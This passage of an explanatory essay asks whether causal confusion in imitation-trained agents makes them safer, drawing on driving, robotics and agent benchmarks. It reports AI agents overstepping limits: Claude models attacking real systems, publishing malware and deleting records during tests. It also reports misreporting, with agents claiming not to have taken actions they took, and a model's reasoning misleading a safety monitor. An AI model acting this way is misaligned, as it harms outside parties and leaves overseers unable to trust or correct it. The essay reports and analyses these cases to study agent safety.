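Johnson and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated frozen lake. Crossing the lake is a shortcut to the goal, but one patch of it, in a different place each time, is unsafe. The experts always know where the patch is and avoid it, but it is visible to the model only half the time. An ordinary imitator would cross at random when the patch is hidden, which they say "would be unsafe". Their model rejects any route that it cannot confirm the experts would have taken, so it takes the shortcut when the patch is visible and walks around the lake otherwise.

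The experiment is a small proof of concept, and most records of human behavior do not contain two people independently facing the same hidden fact. But it undermines the inference that an agent is safe because it is ignorant. When the patch is hidden, the ordinary imitator and the cautious model have the same information about where it is, yet the imitator may walk onto it and the cautious model does not. How much harm an ignorant agent does therefore depends on how it acts when it lacks information.

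### Harm that takes one step

An agent with ordinary permissions can do damage in one step. The reassuring argument depends on the assumption that serious harm takes a long and original plan, which may be true of seizing control of a country. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 leading language models as agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was sound and the other contained a single change that made it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, conflicting evidence or a failed tool. An agent passed the pair only if it completed the sound task and refused or asked about the other.

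The best agent passed 59.5 percent of the pairs. On average, the models completed 80.6 percent of the sound tasks but correctly held back on only 59.1 percent of the others. The failures did not require long-range planning. Seven models canceled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account lacked the money.

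Skill at the tasks did not come with restraint. Within each model, success on a sound task was nearly unrelated to success on its altered version, with an average correlation of −0.10. The models were also no more reliable at holding back when an action would change something than when the task only called for a report. The deluded agent in the box example is similarly insensitive to stakes, though the similarity does not prove a common cause.

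Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested agents in a situation closer to that of an imitator without an expert's private knowledge. They took programming and database tasks and removed three to five facts from each, which the agent could get only by asking a simulated colleague. With all the facts supplied, leading models solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks within three attempts. When the models had to decide whether to ask, they solved 4 to 24 percent. The paper concludes that most of these agents fall into a category it calls dangerous, "confident failure", in which an agent never asks, forms wrong beliefs and delivers plausible but incorrect work. The failures occurred in coding, where LeCun thinks language models work well.

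Neither study attributes its results to confounded imitation. The models had also been trained in ways other than imitation, and Trinh and colleagues instead point to training that rewards finished tasks and does not penalize an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. False certainty cannot be the whole explanation either, as knowing that something is missing appears to be a separate skill from acting on that knowledge. In 45 percent of the cases that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures by Claude Opus 4.6, the model recognized in its written reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Liu and colleagues found that when the warning sign appeared partway through a task, 74 percent of the failures came after the agent had seen it.

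The studies do support the weaker claim that an agent can be skilled enough to act and still be bad at judging when not to. The critics' argument depends only on this claim, whatever causes the bad judgment.

### Protection that further training removes

The critics' last point is that even if confusion does keep an agent from doing its worst, the protection may be temporary. Douglas and colleagues expect retraining to clear up both kinds of confusion, because the new records show what happened when the model itself acted. They add that such training is already central to turning language models into assistants. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences among a model's answers guide its further training. A company that uses this method to make a product more helpful could therefore remove the protection unintentionally.

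In their padlock experiment, the certainty disappears. A player has to set 15 switches to a secret code by flipping one at a time. Only the last five positions of the code change between games. The recorded experts know the whole code, but the model can learn only the ten fixed positions. It also learns that once an expert has flipped one of the last five switches, that switch is right, and it wrongly applies this to its own guesses. The researchers measured how far the model's forecast that the lock would open was from the true odds. Retraining the model on its own games cut this measure from 1.39 to 0.18.

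The model's success at opening the lock barely changed, rising from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, even though most of its delusion disappeared. This counts against the idea that delusion held the agent back. The experiment also gives little support to the fear that curing delusion will release a much more capable agent. The five hidden positions remained hidden, but the agent no longer expected its guesses to be right. That change could matter a great deal in a setting where it could ask for the code.

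Training an agent to ask questions can also make it more capable. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding questions that uncovered a missing fact and slightly penalizing irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking questions in programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something general about noticing missing information. The same training can therefore make an agent less prone to accidents while removing some of the safety that came from its incompetence.

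### The reply that accidents are recoverable

An optimist can accept nearly all of this and still find confusion reassuring. An agent that opens the wrong box does local damage. Its owners find the frog, switch off the agent and fix it. The agent does not hide the frog or copy itself elsewhere to avoid being switched off, because doing either on purpose requires an understanding of consequences that it lacks. A competent agent with bad goals could do both, and the harm might be permanent. On this view, many small accidents are worth accepting to avoid even a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe.

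Someone can think that agents which cannot predict the results of their actions might be dangerous without expecting catastrophe from them, as LeCun does. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, and called them "totally preventable". However, he blames those incidents on poorly designed test environments, not on confusion, and says the agents did what people had asked of them.

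The reply compares the two kinds of harm well, but it assumes that people notice accidents and can undo them. Whether an action can be undone has little to do with how well the agent understood it. A payment to a stranger may be impossible to recover, and a car that hits a pedestrian does permanent harm however confused its software was. People may also learn of an accident late. In 2.6 percent of the runs in which Liu and colleagues' agents should have held back, the agent took the action and then told the user that it hadn't. A user who trusts that message has no reason to try to repair the harm.

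Scale weakens the reply further. When a company runs the same model for thousands of customers, a mistake that comes from its training can recur wherever the same situation arises. Each accident may be local, but the losses add up until someone finds the cause. Even so, many separate accidents are different from one agent deliberately working to keep people from regaining control, and the critics' argument does not show that confusion leads to such an agent. Their best answer is that the confusion may not last, because further training could make a clumsy agent competent while leaving its bad goals in place.

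### What the two sides need to know

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and three of them matter most.

The disagreement depends partly on how much confounding lowers an agent's ability. The reassuring view holds only if ability drops sharply on the long, unfamiliar tasks that a catastrophe would require. The critics' view holds if the agent can still take a single harmful step, so a modest drop would favor them. If confounding spoiled long plans but left short actions intact, each side would be right about the kind of harm it has in mind.

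The sides also disagree about what failure looks like and whether anyone can predict it. An agent that acts smoothly on a false belief, particularly one that has passed every test on recorded data, is much harder to guard against than one that freezes or behaves absurdly. People notice freezing or absurd behavior before it does much damage, and engineers who know where the agent will go wrong can block the dangerous action or require a person's approval.

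Confusion can be a safeguard, because it limits an agent's ability, and it can also cause accidents. Both effects may persist, but only if the confusion survives later training during ordinary product development. The order in which training repairs the confusion also matters. Training that first teaches an agent to doubt its guesses reduces accidents before it adds much power, but training that first teaches it to complete longer plans could make it more capable while leaving it too confident to ask for guidance.

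## How much confounding lowers ability in practice

The most direct evidence of how much confounding lowers ability comes from experiments that train two imitators on the same demonstrations but include a misleading cue in only one imitator's input.

### One extra symbol on the screen

De Haan and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in 2019 on MountainCar (a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated robot with one leg), and the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrations came from programs already trained by reinforcement learning to do these tasks well.

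Two imitators with identical networks learned from the same demonstrations. In MountainCar and Hopper, the first also received the previous action as an extra number, while the second received random noise in its place. In the Atari games, the first received the screen with a small symbol showing the previous action, while the second received the ordinary screen. Like the brake light, the symbol is an effect of the expert's last decision and also predicts the next one.

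Both imitators predicted held-out demonstrations with almost no error. When they acted, the one without the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while the other needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never caught up. In Pong, the imitator that saw the symbol had the lower error on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward, so an engineer who relied on held-out validation would have picked the worse player.

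Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, ran the same comparison on 15 Atari games with human demonstrators, whom they recorded for 1,160 minutes. Plain behavior cloning scored lower in all 15 games when the symbol was on the screen, with a median loss of 26 percent. These five games include the smallest and largest losses:

| Game | Ordinary screen | Screen with previous action | Loss |
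|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 22.4 | 22.1 | 1% |
| Enduro | 319 | 291 | 9% |
| Breakout | 6.8 | 5.0 | 26% |
| Qbert | 8,646 | 3,597 | 58% |
| Demon Attack | 734 | 263 | 64% |

The same cue therefore barely lowered the score in one game but cut it by nearly two-thirds in another. In Freeway the player mostly keeps moving forward across a road, which may be why an imitator that repeats its last action does well there.

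Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tracked where the players looked, and trained a network to concentrate on the same parts of the screen. This raised scores by an average of 27 percent in the games with the symbol and 13 percent in the ordinary ones. In Qbert the score rose to 5,840, still about a third below plain imitation's score on the ordinary screen. The gain in the ordinary games suggests that they contain misleading cues too, although a hint about where to look might help an imitator even without such cues.

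### A cup that always stands beside a bowl

Nobody has to plant a symbol for this to happen, because ordinary rooms are full of correlations. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, describe a robot that learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. Suppose it always stands 10 centimeters to the right of the bowl. If c is the cup's position and b is the bowl's, then c = b + 10 in every demonstration, and the rule

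target = w × c + (1 − w) × (b + 10)

fits the demonstrations perfectly for any value of w. The person meant w = 1. If the robot has learned w = 0.5 and somebody moves the bowl 30 centimeters, the robot misses the cup by 15 centimeters. More demonstrations with the same arrangement do nothing to settle the value of w. Dai and colleagues show that the same holds for linear rules in general whenever the inputs are correlated in this way.

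One remedy is to have people explain their demonstrations as they give them. The teacher sticks small markers on the objects that matter and says aloud what to pay attention to. In a simulated task, a robot had to pick up a red block that had appeared only on the left or right of the table during training. After 120 demonstrations, the methods without markers succeeded more than half the time when the block was in a familiar area, but less than 20 percent of the time when it was in the middle. The robot trained with markers and spoken guidance almost always picked up the block from the middle.

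Ten people then taught a real robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. With about seven minutes of their demonstrations, plain imitation succeeded in about 40 percent of tests. With the same teaching time, adding markers and spoken explanations raised the success rate above 77 percent, even though there were fewer demonstrations.

Confounding probably accounts for only part of these gaps. Both tests put important objects in new places, and a robot can fail there simply because it has never practiced reaching that far. Plain imitation also did well, despite distracting objects, on one simulated task in which the robot had to open a drawer or move a door depending on whether a light was on.

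### Robots that ignore the instruction

Large robot models might seem less vulnerable to confounding because they are first trained on huge collections of images and text. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers usually build one by taking a model that already connects images with words and training it further on robot demonstrations.

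Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested three of these models on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. They first removed the instructions. Then they restored them but asked for a different task that was possible in the same scene. The table gives success rates:

| Model | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the old task |
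|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

In most LIBERO scenes the demonstrators did only one or a few tasks, so the scene predicts what they will do and the instruction adds little information. The model therefore learned to act on the scene, even though the demonstrators were following the instruction. *CofactVLA* (2026) calls this causal confusion. One group of LIBERO tasks uses the same scene throughout. The scene there doesn't show which task to do, so π0.5 learned to depend on the instruction and succeeded only 10 percent of the time without it.

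Some of the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, so the shortcut does not explain every failure. Fang and colleagues isolated its effect better in a further test, where they removed the object that the old task required and gave the same new instructions. Average success rose from 20 to 40 percent.

A high benchmark score can hide all of this. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, found that a very small model that could not read instructions scored at or near the best published results on the LIBERO benchmark. *LangForce* (2026) reports a similar result on 24 tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, where a model without instructions succeeded 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.8 percent for a model with them.

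The obvious fix is to train on scenes that do not give the task away. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, built a benchmark in which many tasks share each scene. They measure how uncertain the task t remains once the scene s is known:

H = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s).

Their training data score 3.78 bits, equivalent to about 14 equally likely tasks per scene. LIBERO scores 0.88 bits, or fewer than two tasks per scene.

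The nine models tested still generalized poorly. On tasks about spatial relations, π0.5 chose the right object or action 99 percent of the time in familiar layouts, but only 46 percent after the objects swapped places. π0 fell from 98 percent to zero. Doubling the demonstrations per task slightly improved π0.5 on both familiar instructions and new combinations of familiar words, but left a gap of about 55 percentage points between the two. In a small trial on a real robot, π0.5 followed 20 of 40 familiar instructions and 6 of 40 new ones.

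These results support the claim that more records of the same kind do not remove the confusion. They do not establish a fixed limit, because Guo and colleagues did not train on a wider variety of layouts. The researchers also note that a newer model, π0.7, reportedly follows instructions better after training on more diverse data.

When Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 new instructions, it succeeded on 24 percent of tasks aimed at objects that had been in the background, 16 percent of longer tasks, and 6 percent of tasks that named a different object. The longer tasks did not have the lowest success rate, which suggests that confusion doesn't hurt long tasks most. But the groups differ in more than length, so this is weak evidence either way.

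### An ability behind the shortcut

A confused robot may be more capable than its score suggests. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the object a robot had to fetch. Five of the six models they tested nearly always reached for where it had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but sometimes reached the object in its new position.

The instruction affects π0.5's arm by two routes. In one, the object's name picks out the matching part of the image, which then guides the arm. In the other, the words affect the action directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn over 200 attempts. By a strict count, the unmodified model reached the moved object 29 times. It reached the object 64 times with the direct route blocked and never with the image route blocked. Through the direct route, the model had learned where the named object *usually*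 is, which was all it needed in training.

They then strengthened the image route and weakened the direct one while the model was running, without training it further or telling it where the moved object was. On one set of tasks, the share of attempts that reached the object rose from 22 to 53 percent, and task success rose from 17 to 41 percent.

So π0.5 could already find and pick up many of the moved objects, but the shortcut was preventing it from doing so. This weakens the case for treating confusion as a safeguard, since a small change to how the model runs can let it use the ability. But the method didn't help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name the model could not reliably connect with the right object. In the older π0, blocking either route never led the arm to a moved object.

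### Learning from other people's experiments

All these imitators learned passively and picked up the wrong cue. Their failures don't prove Mitchell and Pearl's stronger claim that watching can never teach an agent how to find causes. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested that claim directly in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*.

The first task has five variables, A to E, whose causal links change each round. An expert sets each variable in turn and observes how the others change. The expert then receives a goal, such as maximizing E, and sets whichever variable will best achieve it. An agent learned to copy the expert's actions by behavior cloning, without acting for itself during training.

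D never affected E in the training records, even indirectly, but in the tests E depended mainly on D or on a chain of causes that ran through D. The agent ran its own experiments, found the new connection and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value or relying on correlations alone.

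Lampinen and colleagues also gave the agent ten variables and marked the five that mattered in each round. The agent learned to experiment only on those five, even when they came in combinations it had never seen. But it had to intervene during the test, because observation alone did not reveal the new connections.

In a harder task, agents learned and generalized much more readily when they also had to predict explanations during training. Objects varied in color, shape and texture, and the agent earned a reward for choosing the object that was unique in one of these respects. The agent did not know which feature counted, but it could change objects with a "magic wand" to test its guesses. The explanations were short, for example that shape was the feature that mattered and that this object was the only square one.

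In another version, the rewarded object was always unique in all three features, so only the explanations, not the actions or rewards, could show which feature mattered. When a later test separated the features, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape, and likewise for the other features.

Finally, Lampinen and colleagues tested a text version of the experiment on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered. The model could handle a case in which the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had selected examples that worked well for the first two features, so the result shows what the model can do with a good prompt rather than what it does by default.

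They acknowledge that their causal systems were small and had no feedback loops, and that the agents could choose from only a few kinds of experiment. They do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they say confounding remains a challenge for passive learners.

A more important limit for the safety argument is that the expert in the five-variable task starts each round knowing no more about the connections than the agent does, and discovers them through experiments that appear in the record. Self-delusion therefore cannot arise. Lampinen and colleagues' results refute the claim that passive learners cannot learn to experiment, but they do not test what Douglas and colleagues say about demonstrators who act on hidden facts.

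### Why text may mislead less than video

A written account of a driver stopping is more likely than a video to include the reason, such as a child running into the road. People often write down reasons in accident reports, recipes, scientific papers and messages about broken software. Lampinen and colleagues point out that reading about an experiment does not make its data observational. The report still describes what someone changed and what happened next. For a language model, such explanations can partly serve the purpose that markers and spoken comments served for the coffee robot.

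But people cannot write down everything they know, because some of it is tacit knowledge, which they use without being able to state it. Dai and colleagues mention that subconscious visual cues and complicated constraints on movement are hard to put into words. A nurse might write that a patient "looked unwell" and send for a doctor, without being able to say what made the patient look that way. A model trained on thousands of such notes can learn when nurses send for doctors, but not what the nurses saw.

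Other reasons are easy to state but kept private. A company may announce a higher price without publishing the sales figures that led to it. A model could learn from many such announcements that prices usually rest on good evidence, and then treat a price it invented as equally well supported. This is self-delusion again, here in text that seems self-explanatory. Written reasons can also be false, or made up afterward to justify a decision.

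Models do not always act on correct information. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a simple grid with a locked door and a key. The information it needed was often present in its internal activity even when it made a poor move. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still tried to go there. A model that has read good explanations may therefore still act as if it hadn't. Okcu and colleagues do not identify the cause of each failure, so their results are not evidence of confounding.

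### What successful agents show about imitation

General AI models now control robots better than models trained specifically on robot demonstrations. Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, connected Claude Opus 5.5 to a robot arm with software that let it see through cameras, run code and move the arm. It had no demonstrations of the tasks. It succeeded in 104 of 108 real trials, while π0.5 succeeded in 30 and FLUX 3 Action, another specialist robot model, in 49. Sorting the trials by number of steps gives these success rates:

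| Controller | Single-step tasks (27 trials) | Tasks with more steps (81 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93% | 98% |
| FLUX 3 Action | 78% | 35% |
| π0.5 | 30% | 27% |

The general model's successful trials averaged 280 seconds, of which it spent 211 reasoning. The longest task, using a spatula to push four cubes into a row, took about ten minutes. A person could do these tasks quickly, but they require many decisions. In a larger set of simulated tasks, the software called the model about 35 times per attempt.

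The comparison does not measure how much confounding lowers ability, because the systems differ in size, training and much else. The general model could also recover when a collision stopped the arm, while for the two specialists this ended the trial. Still, some of the specialists' mistakes look like effects of confounding. When told to move every tool except the hammer, both sometimes picked up the hammer.

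Bagherieh and colleagues also tested the effect of missing information by withholding direct depth measurements and exact camera positions. Opus 5.5's success rate in simulation fell only from 83 to 76 percent, because it could work out much of what was missing by moving the gripper and comparing camera images. It needed about 54 calls per attempt instead of 35. The success rate of a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, fell from 52 to 11 percent. Missing information therefore limits an agent much less if the agent can obtain it, although some hidden facts, such as a company's private sales figures, may be impossible to obtain.

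None of this shows how capable an agent trained only by imitation would be. Developers also train leading language models by reinforcement learning. That training may have removed confusion left over from predicting text, or there may have been little to remove, and the finished agent's success fits both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, on tasks where the demonstrators knew something the model did not. Douglas and colleagues' padlock experiment makes a similar comparison on a small scale. Chinchilla provides some evidence about a large model without reinforcement learning, but only on a simple puzzle.

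The success of these agents counts against relying on confounding for safety. Even if pure imitators can't become very capable, companies deploy agents that are not pure imitators, and the best of these can already complete many-step tasks that nobody demonstrated to them.

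## What confused agents do when they fail

The case that confounded imitation makes agents safer is much stronger if confused agents mostly freeze, which is a nuisance, than if they mostly crash into things. Driving research is useful here because researchers can count stalls and collisions separately in a simulator.

### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained imitators in a simulated town. The demonstrator was a program that drove well because it knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. The imitators had a camera image, their own speed and a direction such as "turn left". In the recordings, a car with a speed of zero is usually waiting at a light or in a queue, and in nearly every such frame the right action is to keep waiting. The imitators learned that a stationary car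 should not accelerate, so once stopped, they may stay stopped after the light turns green. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

More data could make it worse. Imitators trained on 10 hours and on 100 hours of driving had to reach a goal in a town and weather that they had never seen. Their trips ended as follows:

| Traffic | Training data | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
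|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| None | 100 hours | 55% | 3% | 42% |
| Regular | 10 hours | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Regular | 100 hours | 43% | 29% | 28% |

The last column includes cars that stopped and never started again. In regular traffic, the extra data reduced collisions while it multiplied stalls, which strongly supports the optimistic view that confounded imitation makes agents safer. But on the empty roads, the 100-hour imitators not only stopped for no reason but also crossed traffic lights on red 78 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the 10-hour ones. The extra data also didn't increase stalling everywhere. In the new town with familiar weather, the 100-hour imitators ran out of time slightly less often than the others.

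Chance also affects how an imitator fails. Codevilla and colleagues compared two imitators with the same design and training data, differing only in the random numbers used during training. One braked less reliably and tended to rear-end other cars. The other crashed less and finished more trips, but it often stopped when nothing was in its way. An engineer who trained only one of them would have been misled about how such systems fail.

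Fixing a stall can also create a danger. *TransFuser* (2022) describes a driving system that counters inertia by creeping forward for 1.5 seconds, at up to four meters per second, if the car has not moved for 55 seconds. The stalled car had been safe for a pedestrian in front of it only because it wasn't moving, so the designers added a separate check that cancels the creeping if a laser sensor detects anything just ahead.

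### Repeating the last action

The inertia problem is closely related to a more general habit of repeating the previous action. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) give the example of a driver who brakes for a long time at a red light, then accelerates for a long time. A model that always repeats the driver's previous action is right in every frame except the one where the driver switches from braking to accelerating. If the same model drives the car, it repeats its own braking and never leaves the light.

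Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They expect it when a demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated and the model can infer the previous action from its observations. Two consecutive camera frames can be enough to infer that action.

They looked for the habit in six simulated robots by training a small network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine. In all six cases, the imitator was easier to predict than its demonstrator, and for a two-legged walker the prediction error was less than a fifth as large. The walker fell over because its right knee stayed straight when it should have bent. The same defect kept some imitators controlling another robot, the half-cheetah, from ever starting to move from rest.

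The consequences of the habit depend on what the agent was doing when the situation changed. Suppose a copycat car makes ten decisions a second but responds to the scene in only one of every 20, on average, and otherwise repeats itself. It will react about two seconds late. If it is stopped when a light turns green, the delay annoys the driver behind. If it is moving at 50 kilometers per hour when a child steps into the road, it travels 28 meters before it begins to brake. The car that relies on its brake light has the same problem.

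So these imitators tend to fail by continuing what they were already doing. An idle agent stays idle, but an agent that was moving quickly, spending money or deleting files can cause damage by continuing.

### Stalls and crashes that rise together

In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Wang, Devin and colleagues measured both kinds of failure in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They trained models on 2.5 million frames of driving to imitate the game's navigation system. Each model received the view from the front of the car and an overhead sketch of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the sketch also showed where the car had recently been.

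Each model then drove in eight places that it had not seen in training, with ten runs of about ten minutes of game time in each place. If the car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds, the game's own driver took over, and the researchers counted an intervention. They tested one sketch that turned with the car and another that always had north at the top:

| Overhead sketch | Shows car's history | Error on held-out driving | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
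|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |

When given the history, the models predicted held-out driving better but drove worse by every measure. de Haan and colleagues reprint the figures for the sketch that turns with the car and call them strong evidence of causal misidentification. For that sketch, the history more than doubled the rate of interventions and nearly doubled the rate of collisions. Extra data had partly replaced crashes with stalls in the work of Codevilla and colleagues. Here, both became more common, although some interventions probably followed a crash that left the car stuck.

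The spreads are wide, and those for collisions overlap heavily, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The same pattern appears with the north-up sketch, which makes it less likely that chance produced the whole difference. Wang and colleagues do not give a unit for the distances in their table. Meters would not quite match the other columns, because 1.30 interventions per 100 meters means one about every 77 meters. Different ways of averaging over the runs might explain the mismatch.

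Unlike de Haan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues attributed the result to overfitting to the situations the demonstrator encountered. Adding and removing the history does not settle which explanation is right. The disagreement matters little for the question of harm, because the car with the history hit more things whichever explanation is right.

Newer driving models still have related weaknesses. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that a model can get competitive driving scores without seeing the road, using only the car's own motion and its navigation instructions. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes inertia in driving decisions to the same reliance on the car's own motion. Its design relies on that motion less, but the paper reports planning scores on recorded drives, which cannot show whether a car would stall or crash. *End-to-end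 Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) warns that a car learning to follow another vehicle can pick up a rule from past frames that is so mistaken that the system would be unusable on the road.

*CausalVAD* (2026) describes a potentially dangerous failure in which a model learns that cars on straight lanes nearly always go straight, and so could fail to predict that one will cut in from the next lane. The paper also tests its model with false speed readings, such as zero or 100 meters per second. A model that checks its speed against the camera view should handle these better than one that relies on the reading alone.

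### Capable agents that took real systems for a simulation

The driving imitators were weak agents, but in 2026 much more capable ones did damage while describing their surroundings wrongly. The AI company Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment, which an outside partner had built, connected to the internet.

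In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

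This poses a problem for the claim that long harmful plans require correct beliefs. The models could act effectively because they understood computers well enough to predict what most of their actions would do. Mythos 5 sometimes noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. But it was wrong about whether its actions would affect anyone outside the test. This kind of mistake removes a reason for an agent to stop but does little to reduce its ability to act.

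In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic blamed the test arrangements more than the models and argued that the models had believed, perhaps reasonably, what their instructions said. In September, after a fuller investigation, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed.

The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that its commands had returned during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in the results of only 1 percent of its actions.

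The investigators then reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. Just before the model committed to the attack, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. A line stating that the model had reached the public internet stopped the original attack in every rerun, although in 22 percent of them the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

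Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorized it.

None of this is evidence of confounded imitation. The models were not pure imitators, and the false belief they stated came from their instructions and the misconfiguration. Nothing suggests that they got it by copying people who had acted on hidden facts. Mythos 5 also explained away plenty of evidence that could have corrected this belief, whereas an agent in the prize-or-frog problem has no such evidence before it opens a box.

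Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but one explanation it considers is a little closer to confounded imitation. Many of its training environments are simulations, so the models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That habit would work in training but fail elsewhere, much like reliance on the brake light.

Another finding resembles the copycat problem. The investigators inserted a reminder to deal only with systems named in the task. When the reminder came last in Mythos 5's context, the model stopped at once in 90 percent of reruns. When three turns of the model's own activity followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40 percent. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in two other incidents. The similarity is only in behavior, because what makes a driving imitator copy its last action may be unrelated to what makes a language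 model persist.

The damage had limits. Each run involved a single copy of a model, which kept working on its assigned task and did not try to hide what it was doing. Even so, people were slow to notice. The two affected companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the break-ins, and Anthropic did not find a January incident until August. This weakens the argument that accidents are tolerable because people will notice and repair them.

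False reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. With the model's reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had apparently misled the monitor too.

An unreleased research model did stop by itself after it recognized the name of a real company. This may have been luck, because in reruns from that point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. The investigators then told the model that if a fault in the environment made the task impossible, it could use a command to end the task and give its reasons, without penalty. In every rerun from the point where it found that its original target had gone offline, it used the command within four turns.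 At least in that situation, the model stopped readily when it had an acceptable way to do so.

### An imitator that asks

An imitator can have a similar fallback from the start. The one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) hands a decision back to its demonstrator when it isn't sure what the demonstrator would do. It gives a starting weight to each of many candidate models of the demonstrator, then updates the weights according to how well each model predicts the demonstrator's choices. It doesn't update them on its own choices.

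At each step, the imitator ranks the candidates by weight and considers only the leading ones. A candidate qualifies if its weight is at least a small fraction α of the total weight of itself and all those ranked above it. For every action a, the imitator then uses the *lowest* probability that any leading candidate m gives it:

p(a) = minₘ Pₘ(a).

If the candidates disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. The imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking:

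P(ask) = 1 − Σₐ p(a).

The brake-light problem shows why it helps to ask the driver when the leading candidates disagree. Suppose one candidate brakes for the dashboard light and another brakes for pedestrians. A pedestrian steps out while the light is off. The first candidate assigns probability 0.01 to braking and 0.99 to driving on, while the second assigns 0.99 and 0.01. The car takes each action with the lowest probability either candidate assigns it, which is 0.01 for both actions, and asks the driver with the remaining probability of 0.98. The driver's answer then counts heavily against the candidate that relies on the light.

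Cohen and colleagues tried the method on an invented travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million candidates and had to copy how often the employee chose each of four features, such as a Michelin star. Clients left if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Each run lasted 32,768 time steps, about three-eighths of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, or roughly once every 25 recommendations. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

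The paper also proves several guarantees. Asking becomes rarer over time, though it need not stop altogether. If w is the weight that the true model of the demonstrator had at the start, the probability that it always remains among the leading candidates is at least

1 − α/w.

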